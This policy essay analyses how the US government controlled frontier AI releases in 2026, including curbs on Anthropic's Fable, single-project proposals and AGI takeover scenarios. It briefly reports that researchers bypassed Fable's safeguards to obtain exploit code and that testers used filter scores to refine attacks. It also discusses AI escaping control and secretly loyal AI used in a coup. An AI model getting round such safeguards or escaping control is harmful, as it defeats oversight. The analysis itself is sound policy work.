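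Officials then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as the section on open weights described.

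The Commerce Department had often used "is-informed" letters to tell companies privately that they needed an export licence. It typically sent them to firms selling chips or chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, and had never before extended one to every foreigner in the world.

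The legal basis was also new, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick relied partly on a 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. To use either one, he had to treat access to a model over the internet as an export. The department had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill that would allow the department to control such access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the directive went beyond what the law permits.

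Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same tasks to weaker models, many found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the suspension kept almost nothing from attackers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, though it also reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the changes and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

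The administration blamed the company's conduct. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* complained of the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and its unwillingness to address the government's concerns. Both accounts could be true, since a company can be slow to deal with a minor flaw. But damaged trust is a weak reason for withdrawing a product that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary.

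On June 26 Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, nineteen days after the letter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarizes his terms, which Reuters saw. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments. Publicly, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), which is vague enough to cover almost any demand.

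Anthropic also published its own commitments to give government partners expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work beside the evaluators, and set aside significant compute for government testing and research. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless requests. Some of this continued nearly two years of voluntary testing, but Anthropic was now making its promises to a department that had just taken two of its products off the market and could do so again.

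### Why a request was enough for OpenAI

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6, and showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. Because of security concerns, officials asked it to stagger the release (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). On June 26 OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

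In this case the government sent no publicly known directive. It only had to ask, and a rough calculation suggests why. OpenAI waited 12 days for clearance, whereas Anthropic's Fable was shut down for 19. If a day's delay before launch harms a developer as much as a day's shutdown afterwards, waiting is better only when the chance of a shutdown is above 12/19, or 63 per cent. But a shutdown probably does more harm per day, because customers have by then built the model into their own products. If it does three times as much, waiting is better once the chance exceeds 12/57, or 21 per cent. Civil and criminal penalties would lower the threshold further. Developers can therefore find it prudent to ask first even when officials make no explicit threat and are unlikely to act.

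### A framework nobody outside can read

The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the voluntary framework. The White House met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, CBS News reported that an official had confirmed the framework was final. It was still secret in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Hess had reported that it exempts American open-weight models, but that answered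 only part of the first question.

It makes sense for the NSA to keep its test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services could learn what worries the agency. But this doesn't explain why the government should hide how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can object. Smaller developers have particular reason to complain, because they are less likely to have helped write the rules or to know an official they can call. The headline of Nolan (2026) describes their discontent: *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

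The public commitments that followed were weaker. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, read the September 29 accord between Trump and six companies as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. In December the six companies agreed on deadlines with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company will hire an external auditor and set up an internal team to monitor model safety by December 31. The pledges are voluntary, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the published deadlines gives officials a veto over a release.

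### Licensing, emergency or improvisation?

Conner's article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that this is de facto licensing, meaning that developers need approval in practice although no law requires it. He concedes that no single step created such a system, but argues that together the steps let the administration set the standards, choose who gets early access and decide when the public may use a model.

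Conner worries most about favouritism. The administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. A president could delay one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested. Conner presents both cases as hypothetical and has no evidence that either has happened. They are still worth taking seriously because the secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to find out if one did.

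His description fits June and July well, when Anthropic and OpenAI both waited for officials before giving the public access. It is harder to apply to the autumn, when developers released several stronger models. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't check its text to see whether those models needed permission.

A defender of the government would argue that the models were dangerous and that officials who had to act within days could not wait for Congress. The Center for AI Safety argued that if people could easily get around Fable's safeguards, the risk could be large enough that a government would step in if another technology posed it. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Mayer Brown, though critical of the legal reasoning, accepts that the models' reported abilities give the department's fear of foreign military intelligence some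 factual basis.

This is a good argument for having an emergency power, and few of those involved reject one. Conner proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic's June 12 statement supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. The argument is a weaker defence of how Lutnick used his power. Anthropic said that nobody had found a general way around Fable's safeguards, and that the narrow one in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from older models.

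Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning suggests that the government may instead have been improvising. After the cancelled signing, they wrote that a White House without a settled process would respond to the next threat with whatever it could put together under pressure, which they called "a recipe for overreach". Lutnick sent his letter seventeen days later. Trump had signed the order by then, but the framework it called for was still seven weeks away. OpenAI described its limited preview as a "short-term step" towards a repeatable process.

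Improvised arrangements can be fragile. A court could strike down the reasoning in Lutnick's letter, and a later president could revoke the order on the first day in office. But Pierson's work on institutions suggests that habits and investments may survive the decision that started them. If the order were revoked, Anthropic would still have promised staff and compute for government testing, the NSA would still have tests to maintain, and developers would still know what can happen after a launch that displeases officials. Even if a court ruled against the department, Congress might respond by granting the same power by statute.

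The evidence best supports the view that the United States improvised de facto licensing, at least for two companies over one summer. This was not a deliberate choice in the sense used here. Lutnick was an identifiable official with a claim to authority, but he decided by private letter without an interagency review, and officials then negotiated the remedy with the company concerned. It will be clearer how firmly the practice holds when a developer releases a covered model against officials' wishes.

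### Britain and China

Britain gets access to models mainly by being useful to their developers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving American and British testers direct access to the scores its safety filters assign to requests, so the testers could see how close an attack had come to succeeding and refine it. The company was in touch with the testers every day during critical phases. The work improved Anthropic's safeguards and gave the British government an early look at what the models could do.

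That influence depends on American companies and, since June, on the American government. Lutnick's letter made no general exception for allies, so under its terms a British official would have needed a licence to test Fable. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it has an American parent company and has also signed a testing agreement with CAISI. If the secret framework restricts sharing with foreign governments, AISI could lose early access to the strongest closed models and be able to test only those that anyone can download.

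China's government has formal powers over its own developers. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require security assessments and the filing of algorithms for public services that could sway opinion or mobilize people. This is more open than the American arrangement in that a Chinese developer can read the rule it has to follow. But the measures mainly govern what a service tells users in China. They were not designed to keep dangerous cyber capabilities from people abroad, and Beijing has not used its power to stop companies from publishing strong models.

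### How far does the gate reach?

Controlling the release of models falls far short of centralizing security. In June, American officials decided when people could use certain models and who could use them first. They did not take over the models' weights, run the models themselves or stop Anthropic from training the next one. Their decision also did not restrict models from other sources, so an attacker who lost access to Fable could use one of several others that had found the same flaws.

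The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which extended government control beyond release to work inside the company. Frontier developers recruit researchers from all over the world, so a lasting ban of this kind could slow a model's development as well as its sale. Lutnick exempted those employees from the rule for Mythos 5 after two weeks, but he or a successor could use the same legal theory to try such a ban on another company.

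Government control over release could even help pluralistic security, depending on who gets access first. The order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. If thousands of such organizations had a month to repair their systems before a model became public, they would have a real advantage, since open models trail closed ones by only a few months. But if the trusted partners are mostly large technology companies and security agencies, that month mainly strengthens those who are already strongest. Because the list and the rules are secret, the public can't check which is happening.

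The US government's control over AI releases also affects people in other countries, who, unlike Americans, can't vote for a new president or ask Congress to change the rules. A hospital in Lyon that relied on Fable lost access to it in June because of a US government decision. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and took it as further proof that the European Union needs its own AI. If the EU succeeds in building it, US control over American releases will matter less to Europe, and several governments may each control releases by their own developers but have little authority over those in other countries.

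## Is a single state-led AI project where events lead by default?

Publishing model weights spreads capable AI to people no government can reach, while chip ownership and security partnerships give a few companies and officials influence over the newest systems. But each strong open model also gives officials another reason to want control, and as long as a handful of companies own most of the chips, officials have a quick way to get it.

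### Four places this could lead

A single national project would probably start with a scare, such as a rival's sudden advance or the theft of an American model. The president would merge the leading developers' teams, or pick one team and direct the country's chips to it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes the Defense Production Act as a possible legal route. The Act lets a president control the distribution of essential materials and compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. If the government took enough of the chips, it could stop anyone else from training a frontier model and would not have to buy or seize any AI company. Whether this would work in practice is disputed, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

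A few firms could instead stay private under close state supervision. Reviews before release would become routine, and reviewers would gradually add requirements about security, staff and customers. Rising costs would drive out smaller developers, and the remaining firms would find it easier to accept the rules than to fight them.

Two rival blocs could form if China built a complete chip supply chain. Washington and Beijing would each tighten control over their own developers, and Beijing might stop letting companies publish the weights of their best models. Other countries would side with whichever government supplied their chips or models. Each bloc would police its own members and deter the other with threats of sabotage or war.

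Wide diffusion could also end in emergency centralization. If developers keep publishing weights and prices keep falling, someone might use a model to cause a disaster that defences aren't ready for. A frightened government might then seize the data centres it can find. Because it couldn't recall the published weights, it would also have to watch the people who might run them, so its controls may be more intrusive than if it had centralized earlier.

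One of these outcomes can turn into another. A disaster could push supervised firms into a merger, and two national projects could each become the core of a bloc.

### The national-security argument for one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for expecting a state-led project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to automate AI research within a few years and superintelligence to follow soon after. He thought superintelligence would decide wars, and that it was absurd to suppose the American government would leave it to a San Francisco start-up. He also argued that companies could not keep Chinese spies from stealing their model weights, and he wanted a proper chain of command over anything so powerful. He predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the government would not have to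 own the project, because developers and cloud companies might join more or less voluntarily, much as defence contractors work with the Pentagon.

Others soon made similar proposals. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse also cites a RAND study that found that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights.

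Some supporters of a single project worry more about accidents than about China. Each independent project adds another chance that someone will build an AI that escapes control, so these supporters would rather have one careful project than five hurried ones. But a single project founded to beat China would also be hurried, and cutting five projects to one would not help much if all five were going to use the same flawed method.

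Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that officials would become alarmed and step in. When they did so in 2026, they used release controls and left the developers separate. The years in which he expected a government project have not arrived yet.

### Would one project be safer than several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the options for the United States and its allies and casts doubt on most of the claimed benefits of merging AGI projects.

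A single project would have no domestic competitor to beat, but teams inside it could still race one another. Regulation could slow companies down without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

Merging American AI developers into one project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling their compute might lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead could slow down when its systems become dangerous and still stay ahead. But the merger might prompt China to merge its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or to blockade Taiwan. A large bureaucracy might also work more slowly than several companies. And a government that had justified the project as necessary to beat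 China would find it hard to pause, even with a long lead.

A merged project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best security. It would also be more valuable to attack, so attackers would try harder and start earlier. If it grew much larger than the companies it replaced, spies would have more people and buildings to target. Forethought suggests that merging would do more to keep weights from weaker groups than from China, which has the resources to keep trying. If several separate projects all hold equally dangerous models, they are only as secure as the weakest one. That is a good reason for a common security standard, which Forethought expects the government to be able and willing to impose.

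Forethought's deciding concern is that a single project would concentrate power. Competitors have the expertise to notice a developer's misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best systems to keep up, which gives everyone else access, whereas a single project could keep its best systems to itself. It would also be closer to the White House, because a president can follow one project more closely than five. With fewer experts outside the project, its leaders could more easily make the AI secretly loyal to particular people and use it in a coup. Rules could limit the project's authority and give companies access to its models, but its leaders could drop a rule more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

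Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, though it considers the question very uncertain. The guess rests partly on an estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent. Suppose a merger would add five percentage points to the risk of a lasting dictatorship and cut the risk that AI escapes control by a fifth, and suppose the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of escape is 10 per cent, the merger removes only two points and isn't worth it. If the risk is 50 per cent, the merger removes ten points, which outweighs the five it adds. People may therefore disagree about merging only because they disagree about how dangerous AI itself is. Forethought acknowledges that it has not modelled this trade-off.

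It also argues that the design of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with companies that adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several projects could need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. These designs are similar because each puts one body in charge of the most dangerous step and leaves the rest to many companies.

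### Is a single project inevitable?

Some people think a single project will come anyway, so they consider this debate pointless and would rather start building a good one now. Forethought answers three arguments for that view in an appendix.

Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but more than one may remain. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make money. Suppose training costs each developer $100 billion and total revenue is $250 billion. Two developers splitting the revenue evenly would each make $25 billion, but three would each lose about $17 billion. Competition would also cut prices, so a second developer might need total revenue to be well above twice the training cost. Antitrust law also puts pressure on a would-be monopolist.

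A leader might instead pull away from everyone else once AI does its research. Forethought suggests that governments could prevent this by supervising how the leader trains and uses its systems, or by making it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best, a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips. Officials would have to act before the leader had pulled away, and selling weights would give thieves more places to steal them from.

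The remaining argument is that national security will force the government to take charge. Forethought agrees that the government will want heavy involvement, but points out that it can get this through defence contracts and partnerships. Aschenbrenner partly agrees, since his project could be a joint venture. They disagree mainly about how many independent developers would be left.

### Control without ownership

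"Soft nationalization" here means a government's control of AI companies that it does not own, which is how writers on AI policy often use the term. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), instead applies it to government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals.

This control can grow in small steps. Officials ask to test a model, then to delay its release, then to help choose its first users. They can write security rules into defence contracts and demand background checks on staff. At the extreme, they might use the Defense Production Act to decide which companies get enough chips to train models. The release controls of summer 2026 stopped well short of that.

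Supervision is attractive to a government because a takeover would cost a great deal, might need a vote in Congress and could drive away the researchers who make a company valuable. Supervision also preserves some of the benefits of competition, because rival experts can still expose one another's mistakes, though they may be less willing to expose officials on whom they all depend.

Officials also don't all want the same thing. According to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*, after Trump signed his executive order on AI in June, officials told the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, to pause its similar work while they implemented the order. Trump then gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the lead on the controls against Anthropic. Departments that compete to review models would probably also compete to run a national project.

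In late 2026, supervision of a few firms is the closest thing to a default in the United States. How long it lasts depends on how easily the government could merge the firms into a single project, and how easily that project could be undone. Suppose that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that a crisis leads the government to merge them. If nobody can break up the merged project, the chance that it exists after ten years is 65 per cent. If it also has a 10 per cent chance of breaking up each year, that chance falls to about 45 per cent. So a single project can be unlikely to form in any given year and still be the likely eventual outcome if it is hard to undo. Secret weights, staff doing classified work and control of most of the country's chips would make it hard to undo.

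### Proposals for public ownership

Some American politicians and OpenAI have wanted the government to own part of the AI industry. Sam Altman first pitched a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper proposing a "Public Wealth Fund" to share AI companies' gains with every citizen, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, reports that Trump confirmed on June 5 that officials were discussing stakes. He said it "would be a beautiful thing," according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.

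Senator Bernie Sanders wanted far more. His bill, described in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), would make AI companies with annual sales above $200 million pay a one-time 50 per cent tax in shares. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, and the president would choose the seven people who run it, subject to the Senate's approval. They could not sell the fund's shares or use it to bail out AI companies. Sanders said its voting shares would let the public stop harmful AI developments, and he estimated it would pay each American about $1,000 a year.

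Those payments depend on profits that the companies don't yet make. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion, and the bill allows the government to spend 5 per cent of that value each year, or $350 billion. The fund could not sell shares, so this money would have to come from dividends. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledged that many of the companies are unprofitable.

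Altman's plan was much smaller. He proposed that each leading American developer give 5 per cent of its shares to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 per American. The other developers had not said they would take part. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) observes that giving away a small stake before going public would cost OpenAI relatively little and earn it political goodwill.

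Trump's advisers disagreed about where the shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, which are government investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. The administration had already announced about 30 equity deals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. One was for about 10 per cent of Intel, which the government paid for with existing grant money. AI developers are worth much more, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor that buying a meaningful stake would cost the government more. He also expected no normal dividends for a very long time.

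David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Thierer objects that officials who part-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, instead of leaving that to competition. He would address the risks with broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

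A further objection is that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a vested interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model, as Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes. This was a practical concern, because Altman had pitched the idea of government shares to Lutnick, who had reportedly just warned him not to release GPT-5.6 without approval. Equal stakes in every leading American developer would remove the government's reason to favour one of them. But the government would still profit from protecting them all against open-weight models, which push down their prices.

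The two plans would affect control very differently. A 5 per cent holding rarely decides a shareholder vote, but half of the voting shares in every large AI company would give one presidentially appointed board great influence over all of them. Rival research teams would survive but lose much of the independence that Forethought values.

Neither plan had produced a public shareholding by early November. Roll Call described the Sanders bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign petition from The People United, complains that Congress went home for the election without passing "a single enforceable rule or bill". On November 1, Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, still described stakes as something Trump wanted and objected that they would concentrate more power in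 Washington. A government project of the kind the 2024 commission urged has not replaced the private developers either.

### Could the first AGI project become a world government?

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work in progress, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government without anyone planning it.

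The project would have to decide whom its AGI obeys, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. The AGI might then set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research and each advance speeds up the next. If the project soon had superintelligence and nobody else did, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. It could automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence, and it would hand power back only if it chose to.

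This scenario requires an AI that does what the board wants and an intelligence explosion that is fast, long and concentrated in one project that needs little outside help. The project then has to turn its lead into factories, weapons or political influence before anyone stops it. MacAskill and Hadshar call the scenario speculative, but they think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely and cannot rule out a very fast one.

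How much a lead matters depends on the speed of progress. Suppose AI's ability doubles every year until a project automates its own research, and the project then advances ten times as fast for a while. A follower does the same when it reaches that point. The table shows the leader's greatest advantage, as a multiple of the follower's ability.

| Follower's delay | No acceleration | Tenfold for three months | Tenfold for a year |
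|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 6.7 | 32 |

In each case the advantage shrinks back to the figure in the first column once the follower has had its own period of acceleration. With a six-month delay and a year of acceleration, the leader stays 32 times ahead for six months, and the follower catches up over the next six. To keep its lead, the leader has to use those months to stop the follower.

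The best open models, most of them Chinese, lag by four to seven months, which puts the gap between the United States and China close to the bottom row of the table. China also has far less compute, so its acceleration might be slower. In that case, the American advantage would last longer than in the table.

American developers are closer to one another. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and by late June OpenAI had a model that officials asked it to hold back. This suggests a gap of no more than about three months, though the comparison is crude and either company may have had better unreleased systems.

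MacAskill and Hadshar consider a private company the least likely kind of project to end up ruling the world, because its government can monitor it and take it over. Anthropic's compliance with Lutnick's letter in June supports their view.

No higher authority could restrain a government project, though other countries could threaten war or withhold the parts needed to make chips. An embargo would do little in the short term, since the chips already in American data centres would keep working. So Taiwan or the Netherlands would have to act well before the intelligence explosion, when the danger still looked hypothetical. Insofar as they take this scenario seriously, MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer a coalition of democracies to a single country, under a temporary agreement like the one that first governed the satellite organization Intelsat.

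Merging the American developers would remove the followers closest behind the leader. The nearest rival would then probably be China, about six months behind and beyond the reach of American law. The leader's greatest advantage would rise from 5.7 to 6.7 if the acceleration lasted three months, and to 32 if it lasted a year. In the one-year case, the merger would have created most of the lead needed for a de facto world government.

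## Is it better to decide early or to let an arrangement emerge?

If one AI project could end up in charge of the world by default, people have an obvious reason to choose a security architecture before that happens. But anyone who chooses early will know little about what advanced AI will do or which defences will work against it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Today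 the pollution is well known, but it is hard to change how people design and use cars.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could correct, where they would discover a mistake quickly and could fix it easily. He didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list four features he associated with hard-to-correct technologies: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power and the American space shuttle. The largest AI data centres have all four features.

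Croy objects that keeping mistakes correctable costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much correctability is worth paying for. In 1908, for example, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. He asks only that some of the options people develop be easy to correct. He also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because knowledge comes gradually. That fits AI in 2026, when people have watched models find and exploit software flaws and so know a good deal about that danger, but can still only guess at the offence-defence balance at technological maturity.

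### How hard is each default to undo?

The table applies Collingridge's test to the decisions that developers and governments are already making. The times are rough estimates for the United States.

| Default | Who could reverse it | How long it would take | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Nobody | No amount of time is enough, because anyone can keep a copy | Every private copy, though most uses move to newer models |
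| Data centres and their ownership | The owners, by selling, or Congress and the courts, by forcing a sale | Years, because owners would fight in court and rivals need time to build | Buildings, power connections and experienced staff |
| Contracts and testing agreements | Either party, or a court | Weeks to months, depending on the terms | Trained evaluators, secure systems and what each side has learned |
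| Informal release control | The officials who imposed it, the president or a court | Days to months, because no legislature has to vote | Developers' promises, and their fear that it will happen again |
| Laws | Congress, usually with the president's agreement, or the courts | Months to years, because many people can block a change | Agencies, and companies that profit from the rules |

Publishing information is harder to reverse than keeping it secret, because it can't be taken back. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts how a judge blocked a hydrogen-bomb article in *The Progressive* at the government's request, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published a letter with similar material. In 1940, physicists began withholding papers that might help Germany build a bomb. One paper, which they could still have released later, reported that graphite would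 work well in a reactor. German scientists made a faulty measurement, ruled graphite out and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

Concentrated ownership of compute is less permanent than it looks, because owners have to keep buying new chips to stay at the frontier. If other buyers got most of the next generation of chips, control of frontier training would shift to them without anyone seizing a data centre.

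Contracts and informal controls can change within weeks. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department began in February 2026, and a judge granted the company a preliminary injunction on March 26, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The controls on Fable lasted less than three weeks. However, The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* judged that the United States was unlikely to stop licensing AI releases now that it had started. Institutions can also outlast the policies that led to them. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but CAISI, the testing centre that grew out of it, survived.

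Laws are slower to change. Mark and Scher calculate that White House review of a major agency rule can take up to 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and final review up to 90 more. The total can reach eight months, not counting drafting, and an agency usually has to repeat the process to repeal the rule. Congress can move faster, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that members who want strict AI rules will need a bill that survives a presidential veto.

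Waiting therefore affects the two architectures differently. Developers who publish weights spread capabilities permanently, whereas officials can still undo most of the recent steps towards central control. Those steps remain reversible only while courts, voters and rivals are strong enough to force officials to undo them. If a government passed what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, there might be nobody left who could reverse its control.

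### Ball's case for waiting

Early rules, too, can be hard to undo. Dean Ball, who was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made this argument in a September 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said, and he feared that premature rules would bring about the world they were meant to prevent.

Ball gives the example of open-weight models. If OpenAI were one day worth $50 trillion, widely available models might be an important check on its power, and an early safety law could have crippled them. Ball also allows that open models might turn out to be terrible, and he argues that nobody knows enough yet to decide. The technology could also change. Future systems might learn new skills by consulting a very long record of past work, or by continually changing their own weights. Ball thinks existing approaches to governance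 would mostly suit the first kind of system, but that the second would bring quite different risks.

Ball doesn't want the government to wait on everything. He supports early work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and encryption that can withstand quantum computers, because those problems are relatively well defined. The encryption work has already proved useful, because standards existed when American agencies urged a rapid move to such encryption in late 2026. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, but a year later he supported its milder successor, partly because new reasoning models had made him expect faster progress. His draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* also limits the wait, by combining transparency duties for developers with a three-year national "learning period".

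History partly supports Ball's argument. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Lawmakers guessed wrong, but the law didn't lock anyone in because it soon stopped mattering. Nuclear power, another of the paper's examples, fits Ball's argument better, since heavy regulation arguably made a clean source of energy too expensive to compete.

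Wiblin argued instead for acting a little early, because officials who wait until a danger is obvious may not have time to build the institutions they need. Acting early would let them see how the rules work and improve them each year. He also doubted that AI would soon settle down enough for anyone to get a clear view of it.

The answer depends on how quickly events move and how easily lawmakers can correct an early rule. Suppose lawmakers are choosing between two arrangements. They have a 60 per cent chance of picking the better one today, and would have a 90 per cent chance after three years of learning. But in each of those years there is a 20 per cent chance that events settle the matter first, with even odds of producing the better arrangement. Waiting therefore gives them about a 70 per cent chance of getting the better arrangement. That is better than adopting an early rule that prevents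 events from deciding but can never change, which gives them only 60 per cent. If there is an even chance that they can reconsider the rule after three years, acting early gives them 75 per cent and is better than waiting.

Putting an expiry date on decisions might force decision-makers to reconsider them. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes that decisions to block or release a model should have a time limit and be as reversible as possible. Either decision could be reversed for a closed model, but only a decision to block is reversible for an open-weight model.

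### Contestable rules now or panicked rules later

Frazier and Rozenshtein made the case against delay in May 2026, after Trump called off the signing of his AI order. They argued that the government will eventually regulate AI, so the choice is between careful rules written now, while people have time to challenge them, and indiscriminate ones written later in a panic. They also argued that without rules, officials would still get access to AI models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case.

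They conceded that early rules have drawbacks. A developer that joins a voluntary review releases its model later than one that doesn't. Officials who help choose the first users can favour some companies over others, and a voluntary programme can become the template for a compulsory one. They thought the cyber threat justified accepting these drawbacks.

Ball largely agrees with Frazier and Rozenshtein about modest early measures. Three weeks earlier, he and Frazier had proposed a voluntary testing scheme in *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein also quote his description of the informal alternative as "opaque and essentially lawless". Their argument works better against people who oppose any settled role for the government than against him.

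The events of June support their prediction more than their remedy. Trump's voluntary order did not stop officials from improvising controls on Fable, though a working review process might have. The episode could also favour waiting, because the department lifted its controls within weeks, while a badly designed statute could have lasted for years.

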